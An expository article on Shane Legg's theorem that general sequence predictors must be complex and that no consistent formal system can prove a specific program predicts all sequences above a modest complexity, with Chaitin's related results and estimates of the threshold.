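# Unprovable predictive power and the claim that general intelligence must be found by experiment

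## Predictors, complexity, and why a general predictor must be complex

For any level of complexity, there are computer programs that learn to predict every sequence up to that level. Shane Legg proved in 2006 that, above a modest level, no consistent system of mathematical axioms can prove that a particular program is one of them. He concluded from this, and from the sheer complexity of such programs, that work on very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental.

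Legg first published the theorem in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), in the proceedings of that year's Algorithmic Learning Theory conference. He was a doctoral student at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence near Lugano at the time, and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. He restated the theorem in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), and in a technical report with Poland and Zeugmann, *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (2008). The theorem rests on the simpler result that a program that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself have roughly that complexity.

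### Predicting a sequence of bits

A predictor is a program that receives the bits so far of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next one. Text, prices and sensor readings can all be encoded as bits, so using only two symbols is only a minor restriction.

A *predictor* is a program that, given any finite string of bits, halts and outputs a guess at the next bit. One example is the program that outputs 0 for every input. A program that runs forever on even one input doesn't count as a predictor, and later arguments depend heavily on this requirement to halt.

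A predictor *learns* a sequence if it makes finitely many errors and then predicts every later bit correctly. The program that always outputs 0 learns 1101000000…, where the zeros never stop, because it makes only three errors. It does not learn 010101…, because it gets every second bit wrong. This standard is very lenient. The predictor may make a billion errors first, nothing has to indicate when it has made its last one, and Legg also allows it unlimited time, memory and data. This leniency strengthens a negative result, because a program that fails this test would also fail any stricter one. Legg traces the idea to the theorist J. M. Barzdin and to E. Mark Gold's 1967 work on learning languages "in the limit".

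The sequences considered here are all *computable*, meaning that some program can print their bits one after another without end. Each one is easy to predict on its own. If a program q prints the sequence, a predictor can count the bits it has received, run q until it has printed one more than that, and output the extra bit. This predictor never errs on its own sequence and is only slightly longer than q. Prediction becomes difficult when one predictor must handle many sequences without being told in advance which one it will face.

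### Measuring complexity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on a fixed universal machine (a machine that can run any program). The sequence 000000… has very low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A sequence of a thousand coin tosses followed by zeros has a complexity of around a thousand bits, because any program that prints it has to contain the tosses in some form. For a predictor p, K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions as p, so padding a predictor's code with idle instructions does not raise its complexity.

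The value of K depends on the choice of machine, but only up to an additive constant. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running an interpreter, whose length is the same whatever program it runs. Statements about K therefore usually carry a "+ c", where c is a fixed number of bits that does not depend on the object being described. In his 2026 survey chapter *Solomonoff Induction*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg warns against treating this constant as harmless, because for a given sequence the difference between two choices of machine can be arbitrarily large. For example, one could build a machine on which a short code prints the complete works of Shakespeare. A particular number of bits is therefore meaningful only once the machine is fixed, although claims about how complexity grows still hold when the machine changes.

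Two sets carry the rest of the argument:

- C_n is the set of computable infinite bit sequences whose Kolmogorov complexity is at most n. On any ordinary machine 111111… belongs to C_n once n is large enough to hold a small loop.
- P_n is the set of predictors that learn every sequence in C_n. The program that always outputs 0 drops out of P_n as soon as C_n contains 111111….

C_n is finite because only 2^(n+1) − 1 bit strings of length n or less can serve as programs. It is also enormous, with an upper bound of about 2 × 10^301 when n = 1,000. A predictor in P_n must eventually predict every sequence in C_n correctly.

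### The ideal that no program can run

Legg's question came from *Solomonoff induction*, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It combines the forecasts of all possible programs, giving shorter programs more weight at the start and then moving weight towards the programs whose output agrees with the data. Its definition takes only a few lines, and it converges on the right predictions for every computable sequence, but no program can carry it out. Sterkenburg explains that it is only "limit-computable", which means that a program can produce a series of approximations that eventually settle on the correct forecast, but nobody knows at any stage how far off the current approximation is. A user who needs a forecast must stop the program at some point, and any computable rule for when to stop yields a computable method, which no longer has the guarantee of converging for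 every computable sequence.

Practical predictors exist, such as those that use the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm, but these detect only some kinds of regularity. Legg asked whether a better method might lie between these predictors and Solomonoff's ideal. Such a method would be computable, short enough to call elegant, and universal at least over a large set of simple sequences.

### The diagonal sequence

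Full universality is out of reach for any computable predictor, and the proof is constructive. For each predictor p there is a recipe for a sequence on which p is wrong every single time:

1. Run p on the empty string and write down the opposite of its guess. This is the first bit.
2. Run p on that first bit and write down the opposite of its guess. This is the second bit.
3. Run p on the two bits so far, write down the opposite of its guess, and carry on in the same way for ever.

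The result is the *diagonal sequence* of p. A predictor halts on every input, so each step of the recipe finishes. The recipe is therefore a program that prints an endless sequence, which makes the diagonal sequence computable.

For example, suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and from then on repeats the last bit it received. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence opens with 1. On input 1 the predictor outputs 1, so the second bit is 0. On input 10 it outputs 0, so the third bit is 1. The predictor gets every bit wrong, even though the resulting sequence, 101010…, is about the simplest pattern after a constant one.

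Patching the predictor changes which sequence it fails on, but no number of patches removes the failure. Suppose we add a rule that the predictor outputs the opposite of the last bit while the bits so far strictly alternate, and otherwise repeats the last bit as before. The patched predictor still guesses 0 on the empty string, so its diagonal sequence also starts with 1. A single bit counts as alternating, so the next guess is 0 and the second bit is 1. This breaks the alternation, so the predictor goes back to repeating the last bit, and the sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1. The patched predictor therefore fails on 1101010…, which is barely more complicated than the original's 101010….

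Random guessing does not help much either. Legg observes that if the predictor tosses coins, the recipe can simulate it, estimate the probability of each guess, and write down the bit the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor then does no better than chance, to within the error in the estimate.

All of this was known before 2006, and in his thesis Legg describes the elementary results as well known. Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction. In Sterkenburg's reconstruction, Putnam required a universal method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and showed that no method can do both. A. P. Dawid later made a related point about statistical forecasting. Legg's own contribution starts with the question of how complex the diagonal sequence is.

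The answer is that it is hardly more complex than the predictor. A program for the diagonal sequence consists of the shortest program for p plus a short wrapper, which feeds p its own history and flips each output. The wrapper is the same for every p. If c is its length, then

K(diagonal sequence of p) ≤ K(p) + c.

So a simple predictor does not merely fail somewhere in the infinite space of computable sequences. It fails on a simple one.

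### The lower bound

From here the main result takes four steps. Let p be any member of P_n, so that p learns everything in C_n.

1. p errs at every bit of its diagonal sequence, so p does not learn that sequence.
2. Since p learns every member of C_n, the diagonal sequence lies outside C_n, and its complexity is greater than n.
3. The complexity of the diagonal sequence is at most K(p) + c.
4. Hence K(p) + c > n, or **K(p) > n − c**.

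A predictor that learns every sequence of up to a million bits of complexity must contain about a million bits of irreducible program. More data or computing time will not remove this requirement, because the definitions already allow unlimited amounts of both. Legg adds that an analogous bound holds if the measure of complexity also counts running time or memory, because generating the diagonal sequence takes only one bit flip per step beyond running the predictor, which adds little on any reasonable measure.

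Complexity is necessary for general predictive power but does not guarantee it. A predictor whose code contains a million random bits, each setting its response to a particular short input, is extremely complex, yet it may output 0 on every other input.

Legg takes the result to apply to theories as well as programs. A theory of prediction precise enough to be followed step by step amounts to a description of a prediction algorithm, so if the algorithm has to be complex, the theory does too. On this reading, Solomonoff's short definition has no computable counterpart that covers all sequences up to a high complexity.

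### A predictor that comes close to the bound

P_n has members, so these results are not vacuous. The proof shows that its members need not be much more complex than the bound requires.

A predictor cannot simply run all programs of at most n bits side by side, discard those whose output disagrees with the data, and follow whichever program is left, because some programs print a few bits and then produce no more output. Such a program may be stuck forever or in the middle of a very long calculation, and no general test can tell which (this is Turing's halting problem). If the predictor waits for a program that is stuck, it never answers, so it is not a predictor. If it stops waiting too early, it may miss the program that generates the true sequence.

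Legg solves this by building into the predictor the number h of programs of at most n bits that print forever. After receiving k bits, the predictor runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have each printed k + 1 bits. This always happens, because h programs never stop printing. The predictor then finds the outputs so far that begin with the k bits it received, takes the one whose program comes first in a fixed ordering, and outputs the bit that follows them. If no output begins with those k bits, it outputs a fixed symbol.

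As a small example of how the number is used, suppose there are only four programs of at most n bits. A prints 0000…, B prints 0101…, C prints 0111…, and D prints 0110 and then nothing more. A, B and C run for ever, so h = 3. Suppose also that C is the slowest, and that the true sequence is the one C prints.

| Bits received | First three programs to print one bit more | Of these, the ones that fit | Prediction | True next bit |
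|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | A, B, D | A, B, D | 0 (from A) | 0 |
| 0 | A, B, D | A, B, D | 0 (from A) | 1 |
| 01 | A, B, D | B, D | 0 (from B) | 1 |
| 011 | A, B, D | D | 0 (from D) | 1 |
| 0111 | A, B, C | C | 1 (from C) | 1 |

The predictor makes three errors. After that, D can no longer print enough bits to count, so the parallel run has to continue until C has printed enough, and every later prediction is right. The general proof works the same way. Programs that eventually stop printing are excluded once k is large enough. The remaining h programs print finitely many different sequences, and any two different sequences first differ at some finite position. Beyond the last of these positions, only programs for the true sequence still fit the data.

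This predictor consists of some fixed code plus the number h. Since h is less than 2^(n+1), a standard self-delimiting code (one that marks its own end) stores it in about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits. For n = 1,000 that is about 1,021 bits, plus the constant for the fixed code. The predictor also needs n to determine which programs to run. Legg's proof leaves n out of the count, but the omission does not affect the result. The same self-delimiting code stores the number 1,000 in about 18 bits, and once n is known, h fits into exactly n + 1 bits with no end marker. Storing n first and then h therefore takes about 1,019 bits in total.

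So the complexity of the simplest member of P_n lies between n minus a constant and n plus a term of order log n.

The construction proves that such predictors exist but does not supply one, because nobody has a general way to find h. The reason follows from the lower bound. Suppose some program could calculate h from n. The predictor could then contain that program and the number n in place of h, and its total length would grow only like log n. For large n this falls below n − c, which is impossible for a member of P_n. The number h therefore contains close to n bits of information and cannot be produced by a much shorter program. Even with the right h for n = 1,000, the predictor would have to run something like 10^301 programs at once.

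### Simple predictors and complex sequences

A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. One example is a string of 2,000 random bits, which no program shorter than 2,000 bits can print, followed by zeros forever. Any program for this sequence could be made to print just the string by stopping it after 2,000 bits, so it cannot be much shorter than the string. The sequence's complexity is therefore well above 1,000. Yet the program that always predicts 0 learns the sequence, because it errs only on the 1s in the random part, of which there are roughly a thousand. Lengthening the random string raises the complexity without limit, and the same predictor still learns the sequence.

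This example looks like a cheat, since all the complexity is at the beginning and the rest is trivial. Legg's thesis gives a better one, in which a block of random bits repeats forever. However many bits are removed from the start, the remainder still contains the whole block, so its complexity stays high. Yet a single short predictor learns every sequence of this type. It tries pairs of numbers (*a*, *b*) in order of size, checking whether the bits so far consist of *a* initial bits followed by a repeating block of length *b*. It predicts that the first pattern to fit will continue. Each error rules out a wrong pattern, so the predictor reaches the right one after finitely many errors.

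The lower bound still holds, because it concerns predictors that learn *all* of C_n. The block-finding predictor learns sequences much more complex than itself but fails on some simple ones. For example, a short program can print the binary digits of the square root of 2, but the digits never settle into a repeating block, so the predictor never stops making errors on them. A more powerful short predictor, also Legg's, learns every sequence that can be computed within a fixed resource bound, but it too must fail on some simple sequence that exceeds the bound.

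Even a single sequence can defeat every short predictor, so the difficulty does not come only from the size of C_n. Legg proved that for every n there is a computable sequence, with a complexity of about n, that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. He combined all the predictors shorter than n bits into a master predictor, which at each step copies the guess of whichever has made the fewest errors so far. On the master predictor's diagonal sequence, this current leader errs at every step. Suppose one of the short predictors made only 50 errors in total. The leader would then never have more than 50 errors, yet every step would add an error to some leader's tally, which cannot continue for ever with a finite number of predictors. So each of them errs infinitely often. The master predictor needs only about n bits, most of which record how many short predictors there are, and its diagonal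 sequence is hardly more complex. To learn such a sequence, a predictor needs information that it cannot get from the sequence's earlier bits, however many it sees.

### What it means to prove that a predictor works

The opening claim is about proof, which in the strict sense takes place inside a *formal system*, a set of axioms and rules of inference whose theorems a program can list one after another. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which has a few axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of mathematical induction.

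A *proof* in such a system is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. With S for "the next number after", two axioms of addition give S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) = SS0, a proof that 1 + 1 = 2. The philosopher Peter Suber notes in *Gödel's Proof* that a well-made system has a mechanical test for whether something is a proof, though usually none for whether a statement has one. A program can therefore list all the theorems by going through every possible text in order of length, keeping those that pass the test, and printing the last line of each.

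A formal system can express the statement "p is in P_n". The statement means that p halts on every input and that, for every program of at most n bits that prints forever, p correctly predicts every bit of the program's output from some point on. This involves only programs and whole numbers, and arithmetic can encode both.

A system is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction, such as both 1 + 1 = 2 and its denial. By the ordinary rules of logic, an inconsistent system proves every statement. A system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, because a consistent system can still prove something false. An example follows from Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* formulates as the result that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.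 Suppose Peano arithmetic is consistent, and add an axiom stating that it is inconsistent. The enlarged system proves a falsehood, namely the new axiom. It is still consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a proof, within Peano arithmetic, of Peano arithmetic's own consistency, which the theorem rules out.

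## The theorem that predictive power cannot be proved

Legg's theorem is about statements of a single form, "p is in P_n", where p is a complete program and n is a particular number. In full:

**For every consistent formal system F that can express these statements, there is a number m such that, for every n greater than m and every predictor p in P_n, F does not prove "p is in P_n".**

The order of the clauses matters because m depends on F. Suppose p is a member of P_n for some very large n. Adding "p is in P_n" to Peano arithmetic as an axiom gives a system that proves it in one line, so each predictor's membership can be proved in some system. The theorem rules out a single system that works for every n. But m does not depend on p. For any n above m, F cannot prove that any particular member of P_n belongs to it, and P_n has infinitely many members, because adding idle instructions to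 one member's code produces another. Legg puts m at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of F and of the machine that defines complexity.

The theorem covers only statements that contain p as a complete program, which someone could copy out and run. Once F has proved that P_n has members, it can easily prove that the shortest program in P_n is in P_n, but a programmer can't use that statement because it doesn't contain the program.

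Legg modelled his proof on one that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin gave in *Gödel's Theorem and Information* (1982). Chaitin's proof grew out of a paradox about describing numbers.

### From the Berry paradox to Chaitin's theorem

English has finitely many words, so it has finitely many phrases of under twenty words, and these can describe only finitely many numbers. Some whole numbers therefore have no such description, and one of them is the smallest. But the phrase "the smallest whole number that no English phrase of under twenty words describes" has only thirteen words, and it describes that number. Bertrand Russell published a paradox of this kind at the start of the twentieth century and credited it to G. G. Berry, an Oxford librarian.

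In his 1993 lecture *The Berry Paradox*, Chaitin explains how to turn the paradox into a theorem by making two replacements. The first replaces the word "describes", which is too vague for mathematics. A program describes a number if it prints that number and halts, so the phrase becomes "the first number that no program of under N bits prints". This number exists, and the phrase creates no paradox because it is not itself a program. To find the number, a program would have to establish that no program of under N bits prints it, which runs into the halting problem.

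The second replacement puts proof in place of truth, so the phrase becomes "the first number for which F proves that no program of under N bits prints it". A program can find this number, if it exists, by listing the proofs in F in order of length and stopping at the first whose conclusion has the right form.

The result is Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, which he published in full in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (1974). Every suitable system F has a limit L such that F cannot prove "K(s) > L" for any string s.

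An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose that it takes 5,000 bits of code to list the proofs of F and pick out the relevant ones, and that a program uses this code to search for a proof that a particular string has a complexity above 10,000 bits. Storing the number 10,000 takes about 22 bits, so the whole program is about 5,022 bits long. If F contains such a proof, the program will eventually find it, print the string and halt. But then a program of about 5,022 bits has printed a string that F proves to need more than 10,000, so F has proved something false. If F proves only true statements about complexity, it therefore contains no such proof, and the search runs for ever.

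This argument does not depend on the particular figures. The search program consists of a fixed part, which depends on F, and the number N, which takes roughly log₂ N bits. Its total length grows far more slowly than N, so it is less than N whenever N is large enough. The search may take longer than the age of the universe, but K depends only on program length, not running time.

In the 1974 paper Chaitin also avoided having to store N in the program. His program looks for a string that F proves to be more complex than the program itself is long, so it can calculate the target from its own length. The resulting bound is simpler. A system whose axioms take b bits, written as compactly as possible, cannot prove that any specific string has a complexity above b + c, where c is the same for all systems. Chaitin had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier note by counting the states of a Turing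 machine instead of the bits of a program. He later illustrated the limit by saying that ten pounds of axioms cannot yield a twenty-pound theorem.

These unprovable truths are extremely common. If you toss a coin 10,021 times, there are 2^10,021 possible outcomes but fewer than 2^10,001 programs of 10,000 bits or less, so the chance that one of these programs prints the resulting string is below one in a million. The string's complexity therefore almost certainly exceeds 10,000 bits, but the system in the example cannot prove this of any string.

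Upper bounds on complexity are much easier to prove than lower bounds. To show that a string has a complexity of at most 10,000, it is enough to produce one program of that length and run it until it prints the string. A long enough search will eventually confirm every true statement of this kind.

### Legg's proof

Legg's proof keeps Chaitin's search program but has it look for predictors instead of complex strings. Fix a system F and a number n.

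1. Write a program that lists the proofs of F in order of length, stops at the first one that ends in a statement of the form "p is in P_n", for the chosen n, and prints p.
2. Most of this program stays the same whatever n is. Only the number n changes, and storing it takes about log₂ n bits plus a smaller term. For n = 1,000,000 the cost is about 30 bits.
3. Suppose that F proves at least one statement of this form. The search then halts and prints a program p. With a few more instructions it can run p on any input it receives, and it then makes exactly the same predictions as p. So K(p) is at most b + log₂ n plus the smaller term, where b depends only on F and the machine.
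4. Since p is in P_n, the lower bound on complexity gives K(p) > n − c.
5. Both can hold only if n − c is smaller than b + log₂ n plus the smaller term. This is possible when n is small. But n grows much faster than its logarithm, so there is some m above which it is impossible. For every n > m, F therefore proves no statement of the form "p is in P_n".

If b = 5,000 and c = 500, again invented figures, the contradiction begins at n = 5,521, so m is 5,520. At n = 1,000,000, the search program would imply that K(p) is at most about 5,030, while the lower bound would imply that it is above 999,500.

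The search prints the program with the shortest proof, whether or not anybody was interested in it. A proof about any member of P_n would make the search halt, and halting leads to the contradiction, so the theorem covers every member, including those that nobody has thought of.

This particular contradiction doesn't arise at levels up to m, so the argument doesn't establish whether F can prove anything there.

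### Why consistency is not quite enough

Step 4 assumes that p is in P_n, but the search has found only a proof in F that p is in P_n. The step is valid if F is sound, but the theorem assumes only that F is consistent, which is weaker. Legg and colleagues repeat both the assumption and the step in their 2008 report. Chaitin was more careful in 1974, when he explicitly required that F prove statements about high complexity only if they are true.

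Taken literally, the theorem has counterexamples. One is a system with no arithmetic, whose only axioms are the statements "q is in P_n" for every program q and every number n. It is consistent because it cannot prove the negation of any axiom, and a program can list its theorems. It proves every true statement of this form, along with a vast number of false ones. Legg presumably did not have such a system in mind, but his condition that F be "sufficiently rich to express" the statements does not clearly exclude it.

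Even with ordinary arithmetic, a consistent system can prove a false statement of this form. One example is the system described earlier, Peano arithmetic plus an axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Suppose n is so small that C_n contains only 000… and 111…, and let g be the predictor that repeats the last bit it received. Peano arithmetic can plausibly prove that g is in P_n, since only a few tiny programs need checking. Let p be a second predictor that, when it receives k bits, checks whether any of the first k possible texts is a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If one is, p makes the same guess as g. Otherwise, it outputs 0.

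If Peano arithmetic is consistent, p never finds a contradiction. It outputs 0 forever and never learns 111…, so it is not in P_n. The enlarged system, however, has an axiom that a contradiction exists. From this it proves that p eventually behaves like g and is therefore in P_n. Running p would never expose the mistake, because no matter how long p has output 0, the contradiction could still be further down the list.

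This happens because no finite calculation can refute "p is in P_n" in general. The statement can be false because p runs for ever on some input, which no finished calculation can show, or because p keeps making errors, in which case no finite number of errors shows that there will always be another.

If a statement of the form "K(s) > N" is false, some program of at most N bits prints s and halts. The program's run is finite, and each step is a simple calculation with whole numbers, so a system with basic arithmetic can check every step and prove that the program prints s. If the system also proves "K(s) > N", it is inconsistent. A consistent system with basic arithmetic therefore proves "K(s) > N" only when it is true, so Chaitin's theorem needs to assume only that such a system is consistent.

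Legg's theorem can be protected in the same way. The following repair appears in neither the 2006 paper nor the 2008 report, but it uses only standard facts.

In the lower bound, K(p) is the length of the shortest program that *behaves* like p. A false claim that no short program behaves like p could not be checked in the same way, because two programs have to agree on infinitely many inputs to behave alike. The repair therefore uses the complexity of p's *text*, which is the length of the shortest program that prints p's code and halts. Any program that prints the code can be extended to run it with a fixed number of extra bits, so the complexity of the text is at least K(p) minus a constant. The lower bound still holds with a slightly larger c.

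The repair then goes as follows:

1. Assume that F has enough arithmetic to carry out the proof of the lower bound. Peano arithmetic does, since that proof only involves running programs, flipping bits and measuring lengths. F then proves, for any program p, that if p is in P_n, the text of p has a complexity above n − c.
2. Suppose that F also proves "p is in P_n". By one more step of logic it proves that the text of p has a complexity above n − c.
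3. By Chaitin's theorem, a consistent F with basic arithmetic has a limit L and proves no statement of the form "K(s) > L". Proving a complexity above some larger number would be just as impossible, since it would imply a complexity above L.
4. So F proves no statement of the form "p is in P_n" once n is at least L + c.

This argument does not depend on p being in P_n, so it applies to true and false statements alike. Above the threshold, the enlarged system with the false axiom therefore cannot prove membership of P_n for any program.

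For mathematicians who accept Peano arithmetic and the usual axioms of set theory as sound, the gap in the original proof makes no practical difference. But the repaired version shows more clearly that a valid proof in F that a program belongs to P_n, for some n above the threshold, would mean that F is inconsistent. Such a proof would be no evidence that the program predicts well, because an inconsistent system proves the same thing about every program.

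### Other properties that force complexity

The repaired argument uses prediction only in its first step, where membership of P_n implies high complexity. The rest is Chaitin's theorem, so the same reasoning applies to any property that implies high complexity. If F can prove that everything with a certain property has complexity above N, and N is at least L, then F cannot prove that any particular object has the property.

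Chaitin used this method himself. His 1974 paper extends the theorem from strings to programs that list the members of a set. Some sets are so complex that only long programs can list them. Any program that lists such a set is therefore a complex string, and a proof that the set is complex can be turned into a proof that the string is. Since F cannot prove that any particular string's complexity is above F's limit, it cannot prove this of any set either, once the limit is adjusted by a constant. In the 1993 lecture he gives another example. He calls a program "elegant" if no smaller program produces the same output, and shows that proving an N-bit program elegant takes about N bits of axioms.

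The number h of programs that print for ever, which Legg built into his predictor for P_n, is another example, although he does not discuss it in these terms. It contains close to n bits of information, so for large n, F cannot prove that any particular number is the value of h. If it could, Legg's construction would turn that proof into a proof that a particular predictor is in P_n.

Legg extends his theorem to agents that choose actions to earn rewards, arguing that such an agent has to predict which actions will be rewarded. For example, an environment might have a hidden sequence of bits. At each step the agent names a bit, earns a reward if it matches the next bit of the sequence, and then sees the correct answer. The program for this environment is only slightly longer than the program that generates the sequence. An agent that eventually earns every reward in all environments up to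 a given complexity must therefore be able to learn every sequence up to almost the same complexity. The agent must itself be correspondingly complex, and above the threshold F cannot prove that a particular agent has this ability.

F can prove some things about complex programs. The earlier predictor, which has a million random bits in its code but outputs 0 on every long input, is far too complex for F to prove how complex it is. But F can easily prove that the predictor learns the sequence 000…, because the proof needs only the part of the code that deals with long inputs. Many simple programs also learn this sequence, so learning it does not require complexity and Chaitin's theorem does not apply. F cannot prove "p is in P_n" because no simple program is in P_n, and a proof would therefore show that p is complex.

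### How the theorem differs from Rice's and Gödel's

Two older results are easy to confuse with Legg's. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that there is no general test for any non-trivial property (one that some programs have and others lack) of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its code. For example, no program can correctly tell, for every program it is given, whether that program outputs 0 on every input.

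Membership of P_n is a property of this kind, so Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide, for every program p, whether p is in P_n. This holds even at small values of n, which Legg's theorem does not cover. But Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about individual programs. For example, any reasonable system can prove that a program whose only instruction is to output 0 outputs 0 on every input. Many programs, including all the ones anyone cares about, could still have individual proofs even though no general test exists.

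The lack of a test implies that there is a statement F cannot prove, by the same argument that Chaitin's 1982 paper uses for the halting problem. Suppose that F is sound and that, for every program p, it proves either "p is in P_n" or "p is not in P_n". Listing the theorems of F until one of the two appeared would then be a general test, which Rice's theorem rules out. So there is at least one program for which F proves neither. The argument does not identify this program, which may be one that is *not* in P_n. Legg's theorem is much stronger on this point, because for n above m, F cannot prove "p is in P_n" for any program p that is in P_n.

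Gödel proved in his first incompleteness theorem that any consistent formal system F with enough arithmetic, whose theorems a program can list, leaves some true statement unproved. He started from the liar paradox, "This statement is false", and replaced falsehood with unprovability, which gave a statement that amounts to "F does not prove this statement". If F proved it, F would have proved something false. If F does not prove it, the statement is true but unproved. Most of the technical work went into writing this statement using only whole numbers, addition and multiplication.

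In the lecture, Chaitin recalls telephoning Gödel in 1974 about a new proof based on the Berry paradox. Gödel replied, "It doesn't matter which paradox you use." This is correct for showing that an unprovable truth exists, but the choice of paradox affects which truths turn out to be unprovable. Gödel's example is a statement about the proofs of F, unrelated to prediction. His theorem alone would allow F to prove every true statement of the form "p is in P_n" and miss only unusual statements about itself. Legg's theorem rules this out. It also yields a version of Gödel's result, because P_n always has members, so for every n above m there are true statements that F does not prove.

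Legg describes the obstacle as "Gödel incompleteness", which could refer to either of Gödel's two theorems. Legg's theorem belongs with the first and does not depend on the second. The computer scientist John McCarthy drew the same distinction in *Notes on Chaitin's paper on Goedel's theorem* (1983), a letter in which he complained that Chaitin was vague about which theorem he meant. McCarthy wrote that the argument from the halting problem establishes that there are true but unprovable statements, but does not show that a system cannot prove its own consistency.

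Unlike Legg's method, Gödel's lets a logician write down a specific statement for a given F and, if she believes that F is consistent, conclude that the statement is true. Chaitin remarked in 1982 that his information-based arguments show that unprovable truths are everywhere but do not exhibit a single one. Legg's theorem has the same feature. For n above m, the construction of a predictor for P_n gives one candidate program for each possible value of h, so there are at most 2^(n+1) candidates. The candidate with the correct value is in P_n, so at least one of the statements that a given candidate is in P_n is true. F proves none of these statements, and the theorem does not show which candidate has the correct value.

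## How complex is too complex to prove

Legg says that for reasonable choices of F and of the universal machine, m would be "in the order of 1000". A thousand bits is 125 bytes, less than a text message can hold. He gives no calculation, but his proof shows which terms to add up, and others have since measured or estimated some of them.

### The parts of m

The contradiction in Legg's proof appears once the search program for level n is too short to produce a member of P_n. Its starting point depends on these costs:

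- The fixed part of the search program, b. It holds the axioms and rules of F and the code that lists proofs. It must also recognise statements of the form "p is in P_n", so it needs the formula that defines P_n, and that formula has to describe the universal machine in F's own symbols.
- The wrapper that turns a predictor into its diagonal sequence, c.
- The number n itself, which takes log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1 bits in Legg's encoding.

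The contradiction begins at the smallest n that is at least as large as the sum of b, c and the number of bits needed to state n. Suppose b and c add up to 1,000 bits. Stating the number 1,018 takes 17.6 bits, so the total is 1,017.6 and 1,018 is large enough. 1,017 is slightly too small, because its total is still about 1,017.6. The contradiction therefore begins at 1,018, and m is 1,017.

| b + c, in bits | Contradiction begins at n = |
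|---|---|
| 100 | 114 |
| 500 | 517 |
| 1,000 | 1,018 |
| 5,000 | 5,021 |
| 10,000 | 10,022 |
| 100,000 | 100,026 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,030 |

In practice, m is slightly more than b + c. Legg is in effect claiming that a programmer could write F, the proof searcher, the formula for P_n and the wrapper in about a thousand bits altogether.

### Constants from real code

The proof of Chaitin's theorem needs a very similar search program, and Chaitin wrote one that runs. In *The Limits of Mathematics* (1996), he designed a version of the programming language LISP and a universal machine that reads it, so that he could replace the unknown constants in his theory with exact ones. On this machine, if an N-bit program can list a formal system's theorems, the system cannot prove that any specific expression has a complexity above N + 4,872 bits.

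The 4,872 bits are almost five times Legg's figure, even without the N bits for the formal system. The machine uses eight bits for each character of LISP, so 4,872 bits correspond to 609 characters of code. At six bits per character, the same code would take 3,654 bits.

The wrapper would also take up bits. A one-line program that runs two other programs and pairs up their results takes 432 bits on Chaitin's machine. Legg's wrapper does more, so it would probably need more bits.

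The mathematician John Baez looked for a total that included the axioms. In *Surprises in Logic*, Baez (2016) quotes another of Chaitin's bounds, N + 2,359 bits for a certain version of LISP, and then asks a programmer friend, Bruce Smith, to guess the total for Peano arithmetic in an ordinary programming language. Smith thought the proof searcher would take a few hundred lines of code, or "a few thousand bytes" after simple compression (3,000 bytes is 24,000 bits), and perhaps much less with more effort.

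Smith's guess is informal and concerns Chaitin's theorem rather than m. But the two search programs differ mainly in which statements they look for, so his guess suggests an m in the tens of thousands for code that nobody has tried very hard to shrink. Legg's figure of a thousand looks optimistic by comparison. However, a few kilobytes would equally support his broader point that m is "not so large as to be vacuous".

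### Small machines that set theory cannot settle

People have tried hard to shrink a closely related program, which lists the theorems of ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, the usual foundation of mathematics) and halts if it finds a contradiction. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) explains that this program runs for ever exactly when ZFC is consistent, so by Gödel's second theorem a consistent ZFC cannot prove that the program runs for ever.

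People compete to build such a program as a Turing machine with as few states as possible. A Turing machine moves along a tape of symbols and follows a table that gives, for each state and each symbol it might read, the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. In that 2016 paper, Yedidia and Aaronson presented a machine with 7,910 states and two symbols. It tests a combinatorial statement of the logician Harvey Friedman instead of listing theorems. The machine relies on a proof that Friedman has not published, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, a community page that tracks these records.

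Later machines search for a contradiction directly and are much smaller. They use ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, but the two systems can prove exactly the same machines non-halting. The bit counts below are converted from the number of states, assuming a plain listing of each machine's table. A machine with k states needs 2k table entries of 2 + log₂(k + 1) bits each.

| States | Date | Builder | Approximate size in bits |
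|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | 236,500 |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | 17,300 |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade | 9,300 |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT | 5,100 |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | 4,200 |

BusyBeaverWiki links to a formal verification in the proof assistant Rocq for the 254-state and 215-state machines, but not for the three older ones.

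The size of the 215-state machine helps in estimating m. It shows that about 4,200 bits, plus an interpreter for Turing machine tables, are enough to encode an axiom system as strong as ZF and a proof searcher, which are probably the largest parts of b. However, the machine only has to recognise a contradiction, while Legg's search also needs the formula for P_n and the code to run whatever predictor it finds. A record-setting machine may also use a shortcut that preserves the consistency question without preserving every theorem about predictors, so its size is a guide to m and not a strict bound.

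The record does not show that m is at most 4,200, because it concerns a single program that ZF cannot prove runs for ever. Legg's theorem is about every member of P_n, and nothing in the definition of P_n makes a proof of membership depend on that program.

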